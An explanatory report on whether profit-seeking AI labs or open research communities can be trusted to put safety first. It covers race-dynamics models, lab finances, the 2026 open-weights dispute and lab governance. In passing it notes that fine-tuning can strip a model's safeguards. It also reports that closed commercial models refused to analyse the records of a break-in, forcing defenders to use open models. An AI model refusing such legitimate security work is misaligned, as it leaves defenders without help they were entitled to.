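# Whether profit-seeking AI labs can be trusted to put safety first, compared with open research communities

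## What is being compared, and what it means to put safety first

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, test them mostly in private and earn money by selling access to them. Other developers, including universities, non-profits, volunteers and some large companies, publish models that anyone can download. Critics of the private approach argue that open research deserves more trust because outsiders cannot check the companies' safety claims. Its defenders reply that a company can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but that nobody can recall a published one. They also say that open developers often do less safety work.

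### Terms

A *frontier lab* is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Training a model produces its *weights*, the numbers learned from data that determine how it behaves. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, had 1.5 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or change it, usually by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model legal drafting, but it can also remove a *safeguard*, which is any measure meant to stop a model from doing harm, such as trained refusals, filters or monitoring of use.

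The developer of a *closed model*, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, keeps the weights, and other people use the model through the developer's service or a partner's. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but usually not the training data or the full training code. A *fully open model* comes with all three, so that others can study the work and repeat it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. The consortium is part of the *open research community*, meaning the non-profits, universities, public consortia and volunteers who build or study models and publish what they make. So is EleutherAI, a non-profit whose Pythia models help researchers study how language models work.

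These categories simplify a longer scale. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists seven levels of access. These range from models that no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo, to models published in full with no limits on use. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research consortium, is one level short of the most open because its licence forbids some uses. Developers use the word "open" loosely for models near that end of the scale. Meta has marketed its Llama models as open source, but Bengio and colleagues note that Llama's licence is restrictive and that Meta supplies the code for running the models but not the code for training them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. This matters for trust because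 a researcher who has only the weights can test how a model behaves but has to take the developer's word for what went into it.

### Profit and openness are separate questions

Arguments about trust often confuse two questions: whether a developer's owners or investors gain when its model earns money, and whether outsiders can download the model. Answering one does not settle the other, and all four combinations of answers have occurred.

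| | Closed model | Open-weight or fully open model |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer seeks profit** | Anthropic: Claude 4. OpenAI: GPT-4. Meta: Muse Spark, as launched in April 2026 | DeepSeek: R1. Alibaba: Qwen. Meta: Llama 4. OpenAI: gpt-oss |
| **Developer does not seek profit** | OpenAI: the full GPT-2, as announced in February 2019. Ai2 and the University of Washington: the large GROVER models, as announced in 2019 | EleutherAI: Pythia. BigScience: BLOOM. The Swiss public consortium: its national model |

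Companies build the open-weight models that come closest to the frontier. Bengio and colleagues single out DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Mozilla, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, puts these models' average lag behind the best closed models at about four months. The conduct of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta or the French company Mistral is therefore evidence about what firms do when they publish weights. It is poor evidence about EleutherAI, the Swiss consortium or Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle), which have no shareholders, and the conduct of these groups is likewise poor evidence about the companies.

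Developers also move between cells. Mistral started in mid-2023 as an open-source lab but kept its Mistral Large model closed early the next year, according to a 2024 Chatham House essay. Meta built its reputation in AI on Llama, but Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported in April that Meta's new model, Muse Spark, was closed. By August, the company had changed course again, releasing an open model, Muse Glimmer, and promising the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026). The table therefore lists releases at a given date, and a company can appear in more than one cell.

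### OpenAI's turn from openness

OpenAI has been in all four cells at different times, and its history is the one both sides cite. In its founding statement of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit free of financial obligations. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. The promise was conditional on safety. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the press release as issued, in which the founders wanted AI spread as broadly "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible".

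The founders were less attached to openness in private than the statement suggests. In response to a lawsuit from its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI (2024) published an early email to him from Ilya Sutskever, then research director. Sutskever wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed but that OpenAI need not share the science, and Musk agreed. Openness can also serve the developer's interest. VentureBeat quoted another line of the email, in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes".

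OpenAI has given several reasons for publishing less of its work, and the first was safety. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, for fear that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presents this decision as an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. OpenAI released a much smaller version immediately and a somewhat larger one in May, and shared the largest with selected partners.

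A month later, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control, saying it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. Early investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Microsoft's stake grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion by 2024, according to the Fletcher School at Tufts University. Fortune (2026) reported that the non-profit has since ceded almost three-quarters of its control to investors and employees.

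By the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, competition had become OpenAI's main stated reason for secrecy. The company disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data. Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that the company mainly wanted to keep rivals from copying its work quickly, and that safety would become a reason for secrecy later, as models grew more dangerous.

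Profit may not be the only reason OpenAI became less open. The company withheld GPT-2 while it was still formally a non-profit, though it dates its decision to create a for-profit arm to late 2017, so commercial plans could have influenced the choice. GROVER is a clearer example because the researchers who built it, at Ai2 and the University of Washington, had no investors to protect. They modeled it on GPT-2, used it to study how to detect machine-written text, and held back its large versions when they announced it, according to OpenAI's six-month review of the GPT-2 release.

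### Two opening arguments

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning teaching and research group fast.ai, argued against a proposal to license the development of frontier models. He starts from the claim that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argues that the only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep the model from the public and offer a narrow service instead. But people inside the company still have the full model, which gives them an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them. That advantage grows because they can use the model to build the next one faster. Outsiders who want the same power will either steal the weights or build their own model, which Howard thought would cost about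 $100 million.

Howard thinks this outcome is less safe as well as less fair, because society comes to depend on a few firms with a strong profit motive and cannot defend itself independently. He would rather have governments regulate risky uses of AI, require disclosure, and let many experts study the models, as they do in computer security. He concedes that open source is "not a silver bullet" and that an open model can never have the same safety guarantees as a closed one built in exactly the same way, since anyone can fine-tune it.

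Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept much of the case for openness, including that publishing code has made ordinary software safer on balance because defenders gain more from it than attackers do. But they expect attackers to gain more from the release of models that perform a broad range of mental tasks as well as people or better. An attacker with the weights can disable the safeguards, train in dangerous new abilities, and study the model for weaknesses at leisure. Defenders are slower because flaws in a model take time and money to find and are often hard to fix. Once the weights are published, no one can recall them or make users install a corrected version.

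From this, Seger and colleagues concluded that some models will be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially". They did not think that the models of 2023 were capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, and they recommended measures such as staged release and special access for researchers and auditors to keep some of the benefits of openness.

Both sides agree that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public, and both expect secret weights to get out. They disagree about who gains most from wide access. Howard relies on an analogy with software security, and Seger and colleagues give specific reasons to think the analogy fails for AI. But they say little about whether the firms that keep the weights will use them well, which is Howard's main worry. His fear of theft was still a forecast at the end of 2025, when Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public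 case of stolen weights. Neither argument shows whether a particular developer, open or closed, is careful.

### A test for both kinds of developer

A developer puts safety first if it takes the safer course when that means losing money, time or credit, and if others can confirm that it did.

The condition that a developer must give something up is there because much safety work also benefits the developer. One of OpenAI's team leaders told Kahn that, after the initial training of GPT-4, the company spent about six months on fine-tuning to make the model both safer and easier to use. That work may have prevented harm, but it also improved the product, so a company that cared only about sales might have done the same. A delay that lets a rival launch first is better evidence that a company puts safety first. A university group or a volunteer project is more likely to give up credit, by not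 publishing a paper or by letting another team release a model first.

Which course is safer depends partly on what is already available. The usual measure is *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. OpenAI reasoned this way in May 2019, when it published a somewhat larger version of GPT-2 partly because many others could by then train something similar. Bengio and colleagues warn that this measure has a weakness, because a series of releases can each add a little risk and together add a great deal.

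The second condition, that others can confirm the choice, sometimes conflicts with the first. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, everyone could see that it had given up a release. But outsiders could not fully verify or replicate its results without the model, as VentureBeat noted at the time, so they could not judge whether the danger justified the secrecy. An open project that withholds a model for safety has the same problem. One solution is to give auditors special access, provided that they are free to report what they find.

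Trust in a developer has three parts, and a developer can have one without the others. *Intention* is the will to avoid harm even when that requires sacrifice. *Competence* is the ability to find dangers and build safeguards that work. *Verifiability* means that outsiders can confirm both without relying on the developer's word.

With its first LLaMA model, in 2023, Meta was cautious but lacked the competence to carry that caution through. Seger and colleagues recount that Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved individually, but the weights were on the public internet within about a week. GPT-4 shows competence without verifiability. OpenAI reported that the model refused harmful requests more often than its predecessor, and users could test this themselves, but they could not examine the training that produced it. Sutskever told Kahn, "We just teach it not to hallucinate,"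 when asked how the company had reduced the model's tendency to invent facts.

A fully open project can have the opposite gap. It may publish its data, code and weights but lack the staff or money to test for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can then run those tests, but by then the developer cannot take the weights back.

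## Work out what each developer gains and loses by being careful

Outsiders can estimate what a developer would lose by being careful, even though they cannot see its intentions. A developer that would lose nothing by delaying a risky model may delay it out of ordinary prudence, but one that would lose its market needs a much stronger commitment to safety, or laws and customers that penalize rushing.

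### How competition discourages caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It assumes that the winner gains so much that every team has a reason to hurry. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the team's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

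A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*. Enmity runs from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. There are n teams, all with enmity e and all choosing safety s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × se/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

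Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own skill and the case where every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas with µ set to 1, so a team can make up for the largest possible gap in skill by dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Every team knows every team's skill |
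|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk here. So does knowing how skilled the teams are, partly because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has reason to cut precautions. The risk falls as µ grows, because skill then matters more than haste. If µ is large enough and each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner will probably be a skilled team that doesn't need to take risks.

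Profit plays no part in this result. The teams cut corners because they want to win and care who wins if they don't, so universities racing for a famous discovery could behave the same way. Enmity can come from good motives. A lab that thinks its rivals are reckless will fear their success, and in this model that fear gives it a reason to take more risks. The percentages mean little in practice, because the model has a single race with one winner and no customers, courts or regulators. Frontier labs, by contrast, release one AI system after another, and a lab that falls behind can catch up.

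In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI, add customers, courts and regulators to the analysis. To study a bad case, they assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but concede that latecomers sometimes do better.

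In most industries, buyers pay more for safe products, courts make firms pay for harm, and regulators punish carelessness. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are the most likely reason why drug companies, which also profit from being early to market, do not race to the bottom on safety. They expect all three to be weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and often the developer cannot either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster would cost more than the company owns, so the company has no financial reason to consider the part it could never pay. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and companies can move to another country.

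Each company may then prefer that everyone be careful and still gain by being less careful than the rest. Askell and colleagues write the choice as an inequality. A company does better by being careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the probability that its rival will be careful. The company receives a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless and d if both are careless. Anything that raises p, a or b, or lowers c or d, makes cooperation more likely.

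A company can raise its rivals' estimate of p by showing them what it does, so information about conduct should make a race less dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found, however, that information about skill makes a race more dangerous. An open research project that publishes everything reveals both kinds of information.

### A worked example

In this invented example, two labs compete for a prize worth 100. A safety check cuts a lab's chance of disaster from 4% to 1%, and a disaster costs that lab 200 whether or not it wins the prize. If both labs check or both skip, each wins half the time. A lab that checks while its rival skips wins only 30% of the time. The table shows one lab's expected payoff.

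| | Rival skips | Rival checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab skips** | 50 − 8 = 42 | 70 − 8 = 62 |
| **Lab checks** | 30 − 2 = 28 | 50 − 2 = 48 |

The lab is better off by 14 if it skips the check, whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore skip and get 42 each, though they would get 48 each if both checked. Trusting the rival to check does not help in a single round, because the lab would still gain by skipping.

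The check reduces the lab's expected winnings by 20 and its expected losses from a disaster by 6, which is 3% of 200. Once a disaster would cost the lab more than about 667, the lab does better by checking, whatever its rival does, because 3% of that cost exceeds 20. Courts or customers could impose that cost. Checking would also be worthwhile if a regulator charged a lab more than 14 for skipping it, or if engineers made the check quick enough to reduce the lab's chance of winning by less than 6 points. Harm to outsiders has no effect on the labs' choice. If each disaster also did 5,000 worth of damage to other people, the check would save those people 150 on average, and both labs would still skip it.

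An open project has less reason than a lab to hurry, but it also has less reason to worry about an accident. Suppose two open projects take the labs' place, competing for a prize of 10, in credit and grants, and standing to lose 5 in a disaster. With the same odds, a project loses 2 by checking and saves 0.15, so each project skips the check. A project that does not race has no prize to lose by checking, but self-interest would still justify giving up no more than 0.15 for the check, whereas a lab that did not race would give up as much as 6.

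Askell and colleagues think cooperation is easier than a single-round game suggests, because real developers meet repeatedly and can reward care and punish carelessness. They also expect motives other than profit, such as employees' concern about harm, to push mostly towards caution. Industries have also sometimes policed themselves. American nuclear operators run an organisation that inspects its members' plants, and Askell and colleagues describe it as more successful than a similar scheme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with penalties.

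### What a frontier lab stands to gain and lose

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine, because the company had to publish them before it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027.

Commercial labs have a financial reason to release models quickly. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that models less than six months old had recently brought in over 80% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, and that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had kept the market lead for long. A lab in that position could lose much of its income by holding a model back for several months while its rivals kept releasing theirs.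 Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints.

The company also has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the $68 billion that a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would bring in. Many of these costs are fixed, while income depends on how much customers use the models, so a slowdown would hurt its finances.

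Anthropic could pay for a long delay, but it might lose its place in the market. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale, and that its operations had generated cash in the first half of the year.

Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had called on the whole industry in September to slow down. From the prospectus, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would not do most of this alone, and that it expected to lose to rivals if it did not automate its own research. This is the position of the lab in the example that prefers 48 to 42 but will not risk 28. On the day of the listing, however, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make sure systems are safe, and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise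 on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise would be tested only if a delay lost Anthropic business.

Business customers, however, give labs some reason to be careful. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). These companies have good reason to avoid a model that leaks their data or damages their code. They have less reason to pay for safeguards meant to stop a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon, and they would find it hard to tell whether those safeguards worked.

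A bad reputation would also cost a lab money. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and business, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported. The company also said that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring public backlash and regulation for all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives every lab an interest in its rivals' safety, but it also weakens each lab's incentive to be careful, because its competitors share the damage from its accidents and it can suffer from accidents it did nothing to cause.

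Anthropic faces lawsuits too. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups accuses the company and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's growth has probably made the threat of lawsuits a stronger deterrent. The offering price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so it can lose far more than a start-up before it goes bankrupt, though the damage from a large enough disaster could still exceed that sum.

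Investors might punish caution. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares less. There was no obvious discount on the first day of trading, when the shares closed 17% above the offering price, but that is only weak evidence of how shareholders would react if the company held back a profitable model.

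### What open developers stand to gain and lose

Open developers rarely earn much from the models themselves. Mozilla reports that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue.

These figures seem to describe a narrower market than all AI use. Business Standard (2026) links the one-third figure to late 2025 and to OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many models. The figure is a share of tokens, the small units of text that models process, and it leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and anyone who runs a model on their own computers. The 4% figure matches a working paper described in Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. That paper also used OpenRouter data but put open models' share of use at only about 20%, so Mozilla's two numbers may refer to different periods.

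The gap also appears on Vercel, another platform for software developers. Open-weight models handled 29% of tokens there in June 2026 but received less than 4% of the spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Anthropic handled 32% of tokens and received 61% of the spending, about 14 times as much per token as open-weight models. Use of open models has grown quickly since then. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August, by tokens, had open weights.

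The developer may not receive even the 4%, because other companies can often download an open-weight model and charge customers for running it. A frontier lab can pay its safety staff from sales revenue. A university group or non-profit has to pay for safety tests from grants or donations that it could otherwise spend on training, and a test that finds nothing wrong brings it little credit. However, a delay does less harm to such a group than to a lab, because the group may lose credit but not customers.

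Companies that publish weights usually expect to earn money in some other way. The chipmaker Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and the business around them, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In the Yicai article *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, 吕 (2026) argued that Nvidia wants developers to build on its hardware. Each additional model also creates demand for chips. Nvidia can afford safety work, but its return depends on how widely people use the models, and a strict safety review could reduce that use.

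Governments that support AI development have their own reasons to be careful or to hurry. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, describes Chinese policy as a bet that wide adoption of Chinese models will give the country influence over the future of AI. The European Union, Canada and India also put public money into open AI, which they regard as a strategic asset. A government that wants independence from foreign suppliers may accept a long safety review, but one that wants to lead the world in adoption has the same reason to hurry as a company does.

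Open developers also have less to fear from the harm their models cause. They cannot see how people use a downloaded model, and victims may struggle to trace a modified copy to its source, so lawsuits and bad publicity are less likely. Their main risk is that governments might restrict all open models if one contributed to a catastrophe, so careful projects could suffer for the carelessness of others.

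### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

That threat seemed real in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a free model that rivalled the best American ones. The US government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Twenty-five companies and organisations replied on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

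The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give customers control over their own data. On safety, they agreed with Howard that many experts should be able to study the models, and added that defenders of computer systems need models as capable as those attackers use. They warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

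Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that a company's source of income can help predict its position. The table draws on Axios, Forlini and 吕's accounts of the companies' interests.

| Organisation | Response to the letter | Main business | Interest in open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed at launch | Chips | More models mean more demand for chips |
| Microsoft | Signed at launch | Software and cloud computing | It rents computers to users of open models and depends less on OpenAI, in which it has a large stake |
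| Meta | Signed at launch | Advertising | Free models weaken rivals that charge for theirs |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Signed at launch | Investment in start-ups | Start-ups can use models they could not afford to train |
| Replit | Signed at launch | Software tools built on other companies' models | Its suppliers have to compete on price |
| Google, OpenAI | Signed within days | Mostly closed models in AI | Cheap open models compete with their own |
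| Anthropic | Did not sign | Closed models | Cheap open models compete with its own |

Income does not predict where Google and OpenAI stood on the letter, as both sell much the same thing as Anthropic. On 25 July, before OpenAI signed, 吕 interpreted its absence from the list of signatories as a defence of its commercial position. After it signed, Forlini suggested that OpenAI had a different business motive and did not want the government to decide which models companies may offer. If self-interest can explain both signing and refusing, it is a poor guide to whether a company means what it says. The companies' interests also overlap. According to Observer, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, which all backed the letter, were among the business partners lined up to invest in Anthropic alongside its share sale in November.

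Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He thought a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worried more that an authoritarian state would build the most powerful AI, which it could do without publishing any weights.

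Amodei proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale *distillation*, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories about competition and customer control. However, he disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where he feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

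Critics saw a conflict of interest. AI Central's *Cui Bono* pointed out that chip controls and action against distillation would protect Anthropic's investment in training its models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many people in the labs sincerely hold their views about safety, but that the labs are commercially vulnerable and governments should not let them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, found it suspicious that American labs called for a slower pace just as Chinese models were undercutting their prices. Krikorian, whose own employer had signed the letter and promotes open models, also noted the timing but did not take it as evidence of a conspiracy.

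### Why an interested speaker may still be right

A speaker's stake in a claim affects how much others should rely on the speaker's word, but not whether the claim is true. If Anthropic would warn about open weights whether or not they were dangerous, its warning alone is not evidence of danger. The reasons behind the warning may still be sound, and other people can examine them.

The timing of the warnings is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it first appears. Krikorian himself dates the argument to about three years before the letter, when Amodei told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Open models did not threaten the labs' prices then as they do now. Anthropic's early warning cannot have been a response to Kimi K3, but it does not prove that the company was disinterested, because Anthropic already had a commercial interest in closed models in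 2023.

Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Nvidia and the other signatories admitted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei admitted that a ban that would shield his company from competition would do little for security. Anthropic's prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but such warnings are less revealing because companies commonly list every risk they can think of when they sell shares, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

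Part of the labs' case also has support from someone who does not sell models. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that she did not accept the argument for publishing models with their refusals removed. She found it plausible that such models help security researchers, as supporters say, but thought the harm outweighed the benefit. Her judgement concerns these altered copies, not open weights in general.

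The factual dispute arises partly because the two sides emphasise different dangers. Axios reported that after a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, closed commercial models refused to analyse the records of the attack, so its staff used open models instead. The case supports the signatories' claim about computer security, where defenders can often repair a weakness soon after they find it. Amodei's example concerns biology, where the defence may need factories, trials and a vaccination campaign. Wide access could help defenders in computer security and attackers in biology, so both sides could be right about the danger they emphasise.

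Von Thun takes the risks seriously but does not want the companies to decide which risks are acceptable or who may compete. The same objection applies to Nvidia, which profits if governments believe open models are safe, so neither company should be the only judge of its own claim.

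## Find out who can stop a release or a training run

If a developer should not be the only judge of its own models, someone else needs the authority to stop a release or a training run. To find out who has that authority, a reader needs to know who owns the developer, what purpose the law requires it to serve, who appoints its board, which body reviews safety, and whether anyone can overrule that body. If executives can overrule a safety committee, the committee can advise against a release but cannot stop it.

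The table applies these questions to three frontier labs. The answers for OpenAI come mainly from its *Our structure*. Those for Anthropic come from accounts of its prospectus in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owners** | A non-profit foundation, investors and employees | Founders, employees, business partners and, since November 2026, public shareholders | Alphabet, Google's listed parent company |
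| **Legal purpose** | Balance profit with a public benefit | Balance profit with a public benefit | That of an ordinary company |
| **Who appoints the board** | The foundation | A trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders effectively choose three | Alphabet's shareholders |
| **Who reviews safety** | A staff advisory group and a committee of the foundation's board | A committee of the company's board | Internal groups of staff |
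| **Who can overrule the reviewers** | Executives can overrule the staff group but not the committee | The full board | Executives |

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which builds and sells OpenAI's models, are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

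The law does not say how much weight each interest deserves, so directors may put safety ahead of profit but do not have to. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the corporate form permits this balancing but does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders. Under the Delaware statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a model could not use the duty to challenge its release. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but its board sets the standards and does not need an outside audit.

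Being a public benefit corporation protects directors who want to be careful. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had distrusted him. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public interest too. Anthropic's directors could likewise delay a profitable model and defend the delay in court, but the law does little to push directors who don't want to delay.

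### OpenAI's committee can halt a release

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that was once the whole of OpenAI, still appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. However, Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, describes the Foundation's right to dismiss directors as non-exclusive. The Foundation now owns a minority of OpenAI Group, which is probably what Fortune meant when it reported that the non-profit had ceded almost three-quarters of its control.

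Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained two further conditions, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The first is that on safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", which is stricter than the usual duty to balance profit against other interests. The second is that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The conditions don't mention training runs, so to stop one the committee would have to rely on its general power to require safeguards. That leaves some doubt about models that OpenAI trains and uses only internally.

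OpenAI has a separate Safety Advisory Group made up of staff. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a deputy decides. The AI Safety Index, an outside scorecard of AI companies, has criticised this arrangement.

Among the three labs, OpenAI's committee therefore has the clearest written power to stop a release. It is less certain that the committee would use that power against the chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer described the boards of the Foundation and the company as virtually identical and said the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who opposed the original restructuring plan, worried that the committee's four volunteer members would face immense pressure from the company and investors such as Microsoft. The OpenAI Foundation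 has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He observes the company's board without a vote, so the committee now has a member with more distance from commercial decisions.

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The newspaper attributed the decision to OpenAI as a whole, so it is unclear whether executives or the committee made it. If executives did, the case is some evidence about their judgement, but it doesn't show whether the committee could restrain them.

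### Altman's dismissal and the Musk trial

OpenAI's board has used its strongest power once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023 because it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits and did not need investors' consent. But Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares, campaigned for his return. Five days later he was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

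In 2023, a board with the formal power to dismiss its chief executive could not keep him from returning. Staff might accept a halted release more easily because it is a smaller step than dismissing a popular leader. But a long halt would cost the same investors and employees money, and they know from his return that pressure can work.

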